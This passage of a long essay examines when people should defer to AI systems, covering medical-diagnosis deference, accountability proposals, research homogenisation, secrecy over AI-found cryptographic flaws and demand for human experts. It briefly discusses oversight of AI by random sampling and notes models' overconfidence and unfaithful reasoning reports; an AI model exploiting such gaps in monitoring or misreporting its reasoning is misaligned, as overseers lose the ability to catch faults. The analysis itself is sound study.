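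Peters gives the example of a three-year-old boy, whose brain is more complex than any existing AI. The boy's parents often don't know why he does what he does, but they still have to answer for the damage he causes. Peters also applies Koskinen's standard to scientists, who can't see everything that goes on in their own minds. If responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility even for her own conclusions, which he considers absurd. He adds that Koskinen's view risks excusing companies from responsibility for products they chose to build and sell.

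He is right that people can answer for things they don't fully understand. A company that sells lithium is responsible for its purity and for the warnings on the packet, although nobody knows exactly how the drug acts on the brain. But the example of the child doesn't fully support his argument. The parents' liability gets the neighbour's window repaired without making the boy a reliable witness. Accountability and reliability can each exist without the other. Peters's second definition requires developers both to make the system reliable and to answer for it.

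Koskinen could point to another difference. A scientist's private thinking may be obscure, but she has to publish a justification that other people can examine, while an opaque system may have none. Peters replies that scientists' stated reasons are often rationalisations after the fact, and that software can produce similar explanations for an AI system's output. When there is an argument to examine, it doesn't matter much whether it describes how anyone reached the conclusion. Mathematicians, for example, can judge a proof on its merits however it was found. But when the output is only a verdict, such as "malignant", an explanation made up afterwards may be wrong about what produced it, and the main evidence for the verdict is the system's track record.

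### Should the doctor set her own opinion aside?

A good record also raises the question of what people should do with their own opinions. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons for action that it was meant to reflect. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, shouldn't treat the ruling as one more consideration to weigh. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief, as *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains. On her view, known as preemption, people who recognise an authority on a question should let the authority's judgement replace their own reasons. On the rival "total evidence" view, they should add the judgement to the evidence they already have, though it may outweigh everything else.

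Suppose that a scan shows a lump, and that half of such lumps are cancers. An AI system classifies 95% of them correctly and the patient's doctor 85%, and their errors are independent. In 2,000 cases, they would do as follows:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 1,615 | 285 |
| **AI wrong** | 85 | 15 |

The doctor and the AI system disagree in 370 cases, and the system is right in 285 of them (77%). If the doctor overruled it in half of these cases, chosen at random, patients would get 1,800 correct answers instead of 1,900. This is the main argument for preemption. If a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement will tend to make you wrong more often.

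On the total evidence view, the doctor should also believe the AI system whenever they disagree, but with less confidence, so the view doesn't recommend mixing in that way. If she thinks a lump is cancer and the system classifies it as harmless, the chance of cancer is 23%. If they both think it harmless, the chance is under 1%. A doctor who sets her own opinion aside will put it at 5% in both cases, and may send home a patient with a 23% chance who should have had a biopsy. So the doctor's opinion is valuable even though she is the worse judge.

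A supporter of preemption can reply that real doctors don't do these sums, and that people who weigh AI advice against their own hunches often reject advice that was right. Such people could do better by always following the system. That makes preemption a useful rule of thumb for people who weigh evidence badly, but it doesn't show that the doctor's opinion is worthless as evidence.

Now suppose the patient once had radiotherapy, which left scar tissue that looks like a tumour. The system's testers excluded such patients, whose lumps it classifies correctly only 60% of the time. If the doctor is still right 85% of the time, she will be right in about 79% of her disagreements with the system, so she should go by her own judgement. Supporters of preemption can accept this, since the system is no longer an authority on this patient. The two views disagree most clearly about evidence that the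 system has already processed, such as a ragged edge she sees in the same image. Under preemption she should ignore it, while on the rival view she may count it as long as she remembers that the system's verdict may already reflect it.

The patient has no opinion about the scan, so both views have the same implications for her until she asks her doctor. The doctor's opinion adds evidence, but less as the system improves. If the system were right 99.9% of the time and the doctor were still right 85% of the time, the system would be right in about 99.4% of their disagreements. On the total evidence view, society has a reason to keep consulting experts only while their judgement adds enough to be worth the cost.

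Accuracy may not be all that matters to a doctor using AI. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that using opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though such systems are often very accurate.

### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects letting AI preempt human judgement, because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. He also presents the case for preemption, which is that a narrow system doesn't get tired, can improve faster than any person, and may have fewer conflicts of interest.

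An authority can overlook something that the layperson knows. An AI system's good record and hidden workings may lead users to assume that it has taken everything into account. A doctor might assume, for instance, that the system has been told about her patient's radiotherapy.

Another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, is that a cult member who has let the leader's word replace his own reasons has no grounds left for doubting the leader. Lange thinks AI could trap people more thoroughly, because it can shape what they see and doesn't show signs of failure such as hesitation or self-doubt. The lack of such signs is less true of chatbots, which often hedge. But Marchal and colleagues report that language models tend to be overconfident and to misjudge the limits of their knowledge, so a user can't take a lack of hesitation as a sign that an answer is reliable.

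Lange's remaining objection is that a doctor who replaces her reasons with an AI's unexplained verdict has no reasons left. A human colleague could usually explain the diagnosis in terms she could follow. Without such an explanation, the doctor loses understanding, but this doesn't make the verdict less likely to be true.

Lange proposes that an AI system's output should contribute to a person's reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule: defer to a system that has earned authority, except when

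- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees, or
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The patient with the scar tissue is an exception under the first condition, and probably under the last one too. In ordinary cases the rule has much the same result as preemption. It also leaves out some evidence that should count under Lange's own principle. A doctor who is right 85% of the time isn't comparably reliable to a system that is right 95% of the time, so her disagreement would not trigger an exception. Yet it reduces the chance that the system is right from 95% to 77%.

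Someone also has to notice the exceptions. A patient seldom knows which patients the testers left out, but a radiologist might. Lange considers this need an advantage, because it justifies human oversight on grounds of truth, without appealing to moral responsibility. That justification holds only while people notice exceptions that the system misses. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the requirements for this kind of authority, though some can come close, such as narrow medical imaging systems after rigorous clinical validation.

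### Expert, authority or instrument?

Lange borrows Rico Hauswald's term "artificial epistemic authority" for a system that has earned it. An expert has to know more than most people, but an authority in this sense only has to be much better placed than the person who consults her, and able and willing to help. A medical student can be an authority for her grandfather long before she is an expert. Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons for them, but Hauswald requires only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Some AI systems plausibly meet that requirement.

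In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that AI systems can't be experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise takes. Ferrario and colleagues allow AI at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. But they think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Koskinen's doubts about extended agents apply here too, since a doctor who can't tell when the system has gone wrong contributes little to the hybrid.

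The strength of their argument depends on what understanding involves. If it consists of abilities, as Avigad prefers to define it, AI systems could acquire it by degrees. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, held that these models only transmit information whose basis people have already established. That is no longer true of systems that prove new theorems, although a new proof doesn't show whether the system understands it.

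Another dispute concerns what laypeople's dependence on experts can teach us about AI. Ross (2024), in *AI and the Expert*, suggests this dependence as a blueprint for using opaque systems ethically, since laypeople reasonably defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, objects to this kind of analogy, arguing that experts and AI systems aren't equal "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust just because both are somewhat opaque. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was never meant to show that AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI is a novel case of something that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

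Majszak and Sartori are right that authority doesn't require expertise. But Boisseau is also right to warn against blind trust, because being unable to follow someone's reasoning is never a reason to believe them. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning defers to him because other surgeons have vetted him. Anyone who argues that we can trust an AI system in the same way has to show that something as good as this vetting justifies the trust.

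Whether we call an AI an expert or an instrument matters mostly because the labels lead people to ask different questions. People ask who calibrated an instrument and when, and they ask an expert for her reasons and whether she has anything to gain. Both sets of questions apply to a language model, because it can reply when questioned, as an expert can, but it can't be ashamed of a bad answer.

### What could people properly depend on?

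Marchal and colleagues propose arrangements that could do for AI systems what peer review and professional penalties do for human experts. Some would give people better evidence that a system is reliable, some would help them hold someone accountable, and a few would do a little of both:

| Proposal | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Agreed standards of competence for each field, with tests supervised by experts | Evidence of reliability |
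| Tests of whether a system keeps its knowledge up to date | Evidence of reliability |
| Training systems to be truthful and to admit uncertainty | Greater reliability, if it works |
| An audit trail showing how a system reached a conclusion and what would overturn it | A way to check the answer, if the trail is accurate |
| "Knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of facts that people have vetted | A standard to test answers against |
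| Secure credentials naming a system's owner, developer and version | Accountability |
| Signed records of who made and authorised a piece of content | Accountability |
| Permanent logs of what AI systems ask and tell each other | Some of both |
| Public limits on acceptable error, with ways to correct mistakes | Some of both |

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that records of origin show who produced something, not whether it is true, though having to sign a claim may make its author more careful. The audit trail would also require models to report their reasoning faithfully, which current models don't do reliably. Governments or companies could use the records for surveillance, and the records will have many gaps if major developers refuse to take part.

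Suppose the AI system misses a cancer in the patient with the scar tissue. From the tests, the hospital would have known that the system was accurate on average, and might have known that it was less reliable for such patients. The credentials and logs would show which version the hospital ran, who approved it, and whether anyone had told the doctor about its limits. The patient could then complain to a specific person. But accountability also requires somebody with the power to make that person compensate her or change what they do. The examples of redress that Marchal and colleagues give are public logs of model updates and retractions of false outputs, which would do little for this patient, though they would protect later ones.

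Suppose instead that the tests had covered patients like her, the hospital had followed every rule, and her case was among the 5% that the system gets wrong. Then nobody has betrayed her, just as a careful surgeon doesn't betray a patient who dies. Accountability gives people a reason to take care, but it can't guarantee they will be right. The patient can rely on the system without trusting it, provided she can trust the people who tested it, reported the results and decided to use it on her.

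A company could accept liability for its system's diagnoses and buy insurance, without any doctor having to put her name to them. This weakens one argument for keeping human experts, which is that people go to doctors partly to have someone who will answer for a mistake. If they do, AI's answers alone would not be enough for them, and premise 1 of the replacement argument would be false. But a court would still need someone who could judge whether the company had tested the system carefully enough.

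## What changes when most people ask the same few AI systems?

Suppose specialists have tested an AI system thoroughly and its owner is held accountable for its mistakes. A person who follows its advice may then be doing the best she can. But if everyone follows the same good advice, the community can do worse than if some people had ignored it.

### Why a community should hedge its bets

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) introduces the problem with a fable about eighteenth-century chemists. On the morning of 23 April 1787, the evidence slightly favours the old theory that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston. At noon, Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment that leaves his rival theory with 51% of the support and phlogiston with 49%. Being rational, every chemist adopts Lavoisier's theory as soon as the news arrives. None of them has made a mistake, but nobody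 is left to work on a theory that is still almost as likely to be true. Kitcher thinks that anyone in charge of the chemists would have wanted some of them to be less clear-headed and keep working on phlogiston.

He is grateful for stubborn scientists. Joseph Priestley wrongly defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, and he turned out to be right. Neither man's colleagues could have been sure in advance whether he was wasting his time.

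The same problem arises when researchers choose between methods. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem. The first method succeeds with probability 0.6 if at least five people work on it, and further people don't help. The second succeeds with probability 0.3 if five people work on it. Each researcher would rather use the better method, but if all ten do, half of them add nothing and the chance of success is 0.6. If they split evenly and the methods succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is

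$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.3) = 0.72.$$

The gain depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If the second works only when the first would also work, splitting up doesn't help. Kitcher simplified his model by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed, which here would raise the chance to 0.9.

He also worked out when a community should divide. In one version of his model, $n$ people give method $i$ a chance of $p_i(1 - e^{-kn})$, where $p_i$ is its chance with unlimited help and $k$ measures how quickly extra people make a difference. A community of $N$ people should divide whenever

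$$\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 < kN.$$

If there are ten people and the second method is half as promising as the first, somebody should try the second method when $k$ is more than about 0.07, which means that one person working alone would give it more than about 7% of its full chance of success.

Researchers who cared only about the truth might all choose the better method, but Kitcher found that vainer ones could do better. Suppose each successful method earns one prize, and everyone who worked on it is equally likely to win. Suppose also that the second method's chance grows with the number of people as follows:

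| People on the second method | Chance that it succeeds | Each one's chance of a prize | Chance of a prize on the first method | Chance that either method succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 6.0% | 60% |
| 1 | 12% | 12.0% | 6.7% | 65% |
| 2 | 20% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 68% |
| 3 | 25% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 70% |
| 4 | 28% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 71% |
| 5 | 30% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 72% |

When all ten researchers use the first method, each has a 6% chance of a prize, and one who switches to the second method doubles her chance. A second and a third researcher also gain by switching, but a fourth would lose. Seven therefore stay with the first method and three use the second, which gives the community a 70% chance of success, although none of them was trying to help it.

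Prizes don't always work, because if the second method had no chance with fewer than three people, the first person to switch would get nothing, so nobody would switch. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can take her students with her. If three people switch together, each has an 8.3% chance of a prize instead of 6%.

Now suppose all ten ask the same AI system which method is more likely to succeed. It correctly recommends the first, they all take the advice, and the community is back at 60%. Each researcher got a correct answer, so this is another reason to doubt premise 4, that a correct answer is all people need. If the system had misjudged the methods, all ten would have made the same mistake. When its owner updates it, thousands of users might change their minds on the same day, like the chemists in the fable.

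The ten researchers could ask a better question, such as which method to work on given what everyone else is doing. But if the system tells all ten that the second method needs people, they may all switch to it and abandon the first, which is better. To avoid this, the system would have to give different researchers different advice. They could still agree about the methods, because a researcher can think the first more promising and still work on the second.

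### Can people share too much?

Researchers can also end up doing the same thing because they all see the same early results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, doctors choose between an old drug that they know cures 50% of patients and a new one whose cure rate, 51%, they don't yet know. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better and tells some of her colleagues how her patients did.

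Suppose a new drug is better than the old one, but in a group of ten patients it will cure fewer than half about 35% of the time. If every doctor hears about a few of these poor results early on, they may all give up on the drug, and then nobody collects the evidence that would change their minds. If each doctor hears from only a couple of colleagues, some will probably miss the bad news and keep prescribing the drug. Zollman found that communities that shared less could settle on the better option more often, though they took longer, and some patients would get the worse drug in the meantime.

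Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the model's settings and found that the benefit of reducing contact between researchers often disappeared. The benefit depends on the question being hard. If the new drug cured 60% of patients and each doctor treated 1,000 of them, bad luck would almost never hide the difference, and sharing results would only help doctors reach the right answer sooner. Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation".

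So Zollman's result suggests that somebody should keep testing an option that looks slightly worse, but it is not a good reason to keep scientists away from each other's findings, or from AI systems that summarise them. Relying on one AI adviser could make such testing less likely than sharing results does, because doctors who see each other's results can still interpret them differently, while those who ask the same system may all get its interpretation.

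### Does AI use narrow research?

There is evidence that research using AI clusters around the same topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that applied AI methods. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The spread was typically 4.63% smaller for samples of AI papers than for samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less than usual, which suggests that their authors built less on one another's results.

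Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. In Kitcher's model, competition for credit spreads scientists across different problems, but here the rewards seem to go to those who work on the same problems as many others. Hao and colleagues found that where scientists used AI depended most on the availability of data and hardly at all on a topic's popularity or funding. They worry that science will neglect questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena began.

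AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so these results don't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. Most of those papers used older machine-learning methods, not chatbots. Hao and colleagues can't be sure that AI caused the clustering, since scientists who already preferred topics with plenty of data had the most reason to adopt AI. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), a study of 227 million scholarly works, also found that research using AI was concentrated on fewer topics, but it can't establish that AI was the cause either.

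Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found the opposite trend after chatbots became popular. They followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in or near biomedicine. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. In the major fields, papers also became more evenly spread across topics.

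Scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI moved around most, but they already did before 2022. The gap between them and other scientists then widened, possibly because AI helped adventurous people become more adventurous. Changes in funding or remote work after the pandemic could also have contributed.

Both studies could be right, because Hao and colleagues studied AI as a research method, while Zheng and colleagues studied what scientists did once they had chatbots. A biologist might use a chatbot to move into materials science, then apply machine learning to the same large dataset as everyone else in that field. Zheng and colleagues also found that heavy users' range depended less on having collaborators from other fields. Perhaps they were asking an AI system what they would once have asked a colleague. If so, scientists could move between fields more freely while getting more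 of their advice from the same few AI systems.

Individual papers can also be original while the collection becomes more uniform. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared over a million publications and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by novelty and citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools stood out more for unusual combinations of earlier work than for new terms.

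In these studies, people still chose what to work on. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested what happens when AI systems propose the research. They gave sets of five related papers to five kinds of research agent, ran the agents on five language models, and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Most of the agents could search for more papers, and all had instructions to be original. The average distance between two ideas in the same area was 0.554, which is 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers. Ideas from two different models were only slightly further apart, at 0.570, so asking a second company's model would not have added much variety.

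Mathematics was the only exception among the 12 fields. GPT-5.4 produced the narrowest range of ideas; the other models tested were all fairly small open ones. Newer models may do better, and some of the similarity could come from the models' uniform writing style rather than their ideas. But in all 12 fields, the agents also stayed closer to their starting papers than human researchers did when they later cited those papers.

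### Do people's ideas and opinions become more alike?

AI can improve each person's ideas while making them more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT for tasks such as designing a toy came up with ideas that judges rated as more creative. But when other researchers compared the toy ideas, only 6% of those developed with ChatGPT were unique, while all of those developed without it were. A company that hires 50 designers might therefore prefer that some of them work without ChatGPT, even though it would want a single designer to use it.

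Opinions can converge in a similar way. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. When the representatives wrote opinions on their own, the average similarity between the opinions was 0.745, where 1 means identical. When they interviewed people about the topic first, it was 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that AI had written on its own began identically. If people let such a system speak for them without first being asked what they think, the result could look like a consensus that they don't share.

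Other evidence on opinion is less clear. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which discussion brought the most extreme members of each group closer together, most of all in groups that had prepared with an AI guide. But people changed their own views by about the same amount with or without the guide. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), an all-human network ended with more varied opinions than networks that included AI, but the researchers ran the all-human network only once. A group also needs to converge when it has to reach a decision, though convergence does harm when people stop looking for alternatives too soon.

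### Can one system try many things at once?

A company can use one AI system to pursue many approaches. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and it could just as easily tell five agents to use one method and five to use another, without needing prizes to spread them out. If computing power were cheap enough, it could put ten agents on each method and do better than the divided community of ten. The company would be like the "philosopher-monarch" whom Kitcher imagines assigning scientists to projects.

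Developers can also train a model to produce a wider range of ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's score for covering different kinds of research from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to covering roughly 1.4 more of the seven kinds. How people use AI also matters. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI system that asked people questions, instead of making suggestions, made their ideas more varied than before.

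Asking for variety can backfire. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes an attempt to make a set of product ideas more varied by having an AI system make each one bolder. The ideas became much more alike, and many ended up featuring scents. Other prompts worked better, but people without AI still produced the most varied ideas.

Narrowing may also be temporary. Joshua Gans, the economist who criticised the mathematicians' protest, has built models in which moderately capable AI makes familiar questions easier to work on, so scientists do more of that work. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they turn to novel research only when AI is capable enough. Nobody has yet tested this against data from a period when scientists had such systems.

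An AI system may be able to spread its users over many approaches, but its users and the company that runs it may not want it to. A researcher who asks for the best method doesn't want the second-best one for the good of the community, and a company that gave it to her might lose a customer. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that when everyone used the same AI agent, their work got better and took less effort, but it became less varied as more people adopted the agent. Giving people agents that worked in different ways helped. Users can see that their own work is better and takes less effort, but they would have to compare the work of many users to notice the lost variety.

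Kitcher also assumed that his monarch could judge the merits of theories without error, which no AI company can do. If a company's staff and models wrongly rate a method as hopeless, none of its agents will try it. Du Toit didn't need permission to keep working on continental drift, but a researcher today may need a company's model to pursue an idea, and the company could refuse or charge more than she can afford.

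### Depending on the owners

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Collas (2026) writes that "the means of knowledge production belong to someone else". He thinks mathematicians are better protected than other researchers because anyone can check a proof without the prover's permission. In other fields, someone who wants to check an AI company's claims must ask the company for access, which it can quietly withdraw.

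Even in mathematics, this protection works only if the company publishes the proof. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

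People had little information about the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found. The companies didn't tell Bitcoin owners, for example, whether the flaws affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out. It also describes two official notices from 2 December. In one, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but not yet close, but readers could not find out whether the officials meant that.

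There are good reasons to believe the weaknesses are real. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and they would be unlikely to take on that expense to support a false story.

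But outsiders can use this evidence only to assess the source. The British confirmation is much stronger evidence if the agency's own mathematicians worked through the discovery than if they relied on what the Americans told them. The public also depends on the companies to protect the methods from theft, and on officials to say so if the threat becomes immediate.

Secrecy may still be right, because banks, hospitals and governments need years to replace their cryptography, while attackers could start using a published method at once. Anthropic doesn't keep all such findings secret. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of two attacks that didn't affect systems in use, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher.

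Outsiders could check some of that work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can test whether the attack recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check, and even with a formal proof, experts would often have to confirm that the theorem proved is the right one.

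If the companies have a working attack, they could prove it without publishing the method, for instance by forging a signature on a message that outsiders choose. But this would tell attackers which algorithm to study. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These should hinder criminals, but they would also hinder an independent cryptographer who wanted to use the same models to test the companies' claim.

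Laypeople who relied on an open profession of cryptographers couldn't follow the arguments either. But any cryptographer could study a published method, try to break it and announce the result, so laypeople could expect somebody to object to a false claim. In this case, the companies and governments choose who can check the claim. Everyone else, even a cryptographer with thirty years of experience, has to take the companies and governments at their word.

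Experts have never shared everything. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he always thinks twice before discussing his ideas, because a dishonest colleague might take them. Governments have kept larger secrets. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. But within a few years of the GCHQ discovery, academics in the United States found the same principles independently and published them. They could do so because they didn't need anything GCHQ owned.

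Researchers may also rediscover the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. The companies point out that other countries have labs too. But if the discovery takes a model as powerful as theirs, only people with access to one can make it. The companies set no date for publishing their methods. The case for secrecy will weaken as systems switch to the newer standards, although criminals might still be able to read old encrypted messages they have stored. Outsiders can judge whether waiting was right only if the companies eventually publish both the methods and the dates.

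## If answers become cheap, will society need fewer experts or more?

Cheap answers can reduce the demand for experts or increase it, depending on how many more answers society wants. An engineer who used to need ten hours for a calculation may need only one hour to check an AI system's version. If society wants as many calculations as before, it then needs a tenth as many engineers. But if lower prices lead society to want twenty times as many calculations, it needs twice as many engineers.

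According to premise 5, the supply of good answers does not depend on experts. If it does, a fall in demand for them could be dangerous, because few people will spend ten years becoming experts unless they expect somebody to want their help.

### When the truth gets harder to tell

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Campante (2026) points out that AI is very good at producing "expert-looking" content, which non-experts find hard to judge. He argues that this makes people who can still tell what is true more valuable, even if they make more mistakes than they used to.

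Suppose people can tell true claims from false ones 80% of the time on their own and 95% of the time with an expert's help. The expert adds 15 percentage points. If convincing fakes reduce these figures to 55% and 85%, people with an expert's help are less accurate than before, but the expert now adds 30 points. The expert's contribution grows only if accuracy falls less with help than without it. If fakes reduced the 95% to 60% instead, the expert would add only five points.

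Campante, Durante and colleagues tested the idea with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026). In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took an online quiz. About half of them, chosen at random, looked at three pairs of pictures and tried to pick out the AI-generated ones. The others saw only real pictures and said which countries they came from. The first group got 28% of the answers right and the second group 88%. The researchers could also track about 6,000 of these readers on the newspaper's site afterwards.

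| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in news outlets and platforms overall | Down about 0.1 standard deviations |
| Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | Down 0.02 points, from about 2.9 out of 3 |
| How much readers said they would pay | No detectable change |
| Daily visits in the first three days | Up about 2.5% |
| Daily visits 16 to 20 days later | No detectable change |
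| Readers still subscribing after five months | Up 1.2 percentage points, or about a third fewer cancellations |

Readers trusted the newspaper slightly less but used it slightly more, as Campante's argument predicts. The fall in cancellations is impressive for a four-minute quiz. But a February 2026 survey of a different sample, intended to measure longer-run effects, found no change in concern or trust.

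News readers are only a limited stand-in for people who use expert knowledge. Almost all of these readers already paid for the newspaper. Heavy readers made about 0.26 more visits a day after the quiz, while light readers' visits did not change. Someone who has never consulted a structural engineer may be more like a light reader. Visiting a news site also takes a few seconds, whereas an engineer's review can cost thousands of dollars.

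The quiz also made readers notice how bad they were at spotting fakes, and everyday life may not do that. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. On average, the image made little difference to demand for the outlet's newsletter, and people were poor at remembering where it had come from.

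A more important difference is that the pictures in the quiz were fakes, while most of a good AI system's answers are right. An expert who reviews those answers has few errors to find, like the engineer who checks retaining walls. So AI makes experts more valuable in the way Campante describes only where errors become harder to spot more quickly than they become rarer.

His main example doesn't fit his argument well either. He doubts whether people can tell that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but a proof assistant had already checked it. Mathematicians do find the proof hard to understand, which is a separate problem. Campante has a better answer for people who say understanding doesn't matter as long as something works. He argues that somebody still has to find out whether it works, so demand shifts to people who know how to run tests, as in experimental physics and drug trials.

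### An expert at every control

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, expects a "tsunami of skilled jobs" for another reason. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. He observes that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, and concludes that people must keep control of AI. Older software followed instructions that people wrote, but leading AI systems are opaque. Loh therefore wants an expert in charge wherever such a system controls something important, from banking to drinking water.

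He expects these points of control to multiply until there are far too few people to staff them. Either AI companies will then slow to the pace of the people who can oversee their systems, or disasters will force them to.

This argument concerns how many experts society ought to employ, and it doesn't show that anyone will hire them. Loh's observation about species also makes his remedy look doubtful. If more capable beings don't stay under the control of less capable ones, an expert overseeing AI may be in charge only in name. Loh quotes Geoffrey Hinton's one good counterexample, a baby controlling its mother, but the baby's control doesn't come from expertise.

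Oversight may also take fewer people than Loh expects. An engineer at a water company might examine a random 50 of the 10,000 decisions that an AI system makes there each day. If 1% of the decisions are faulty, she has about a 40% chance of finding a faulty one on a given day, and a 97% chance of finding one within a week. So one person can detect a recurring fault in a system that makes far more decisions than she could read. But she would almost certainly miss a single decision that poisons the water. To catch that, the company would have to check every decision, probably with another AI system.

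### A reserve of people who can understand

Amit Sahai, who imagined the one-terawatt fusion plant, wants a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically sophisticated people whom society could call on to study important discoveries made with AI, often far from their own fields. He remembers fellow students who gave up mathematics because others understood new ideas much faster. He expects AI to put every mathematician in that position, and thinks the profession would abandon its responsibility to humanity if it gave up too. He pictures many research groups, each spending a term or a year trying to understand one set of AI's ideas with AI's help.

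Sahai considers the objection that AI will make people so effective that fewer will be needed for this work. He replies that understanding takes time and that people can work only at a sustainable pace. That is a good reason to think each discovery will take many hours to understand, but it doesn't show that people have to understand every discovery. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 groups of results. If each group took five people a third of a year, that release alone would require 620 person-years. A reserve would have to choose which results to study, and it could reasonably skip most of these because they don't affect anybody's safety.

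Somebody would also have to pay the members of the reserve before knowing what they would be needed for, as a town pays its fire brigade. A single company would gain too little to justify the cost, so the money would probably have to come from governments or charities.

Other mathematicians also expect people to remain necessary. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) reports that Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences thinks human expertise will remain essential for finding promising questions, supplying key ideas and assessing how reliable AI's results are. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) suggests that mathematicians could use AI to repair and formalize the existing literature. Mathematicians have an obvious interest in concluding that they will still be needed, and AI can already do much of the work described here, as Axiom's agents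 showed with the classification of finite simple groups.

### Would anyone pay to keep people involved?

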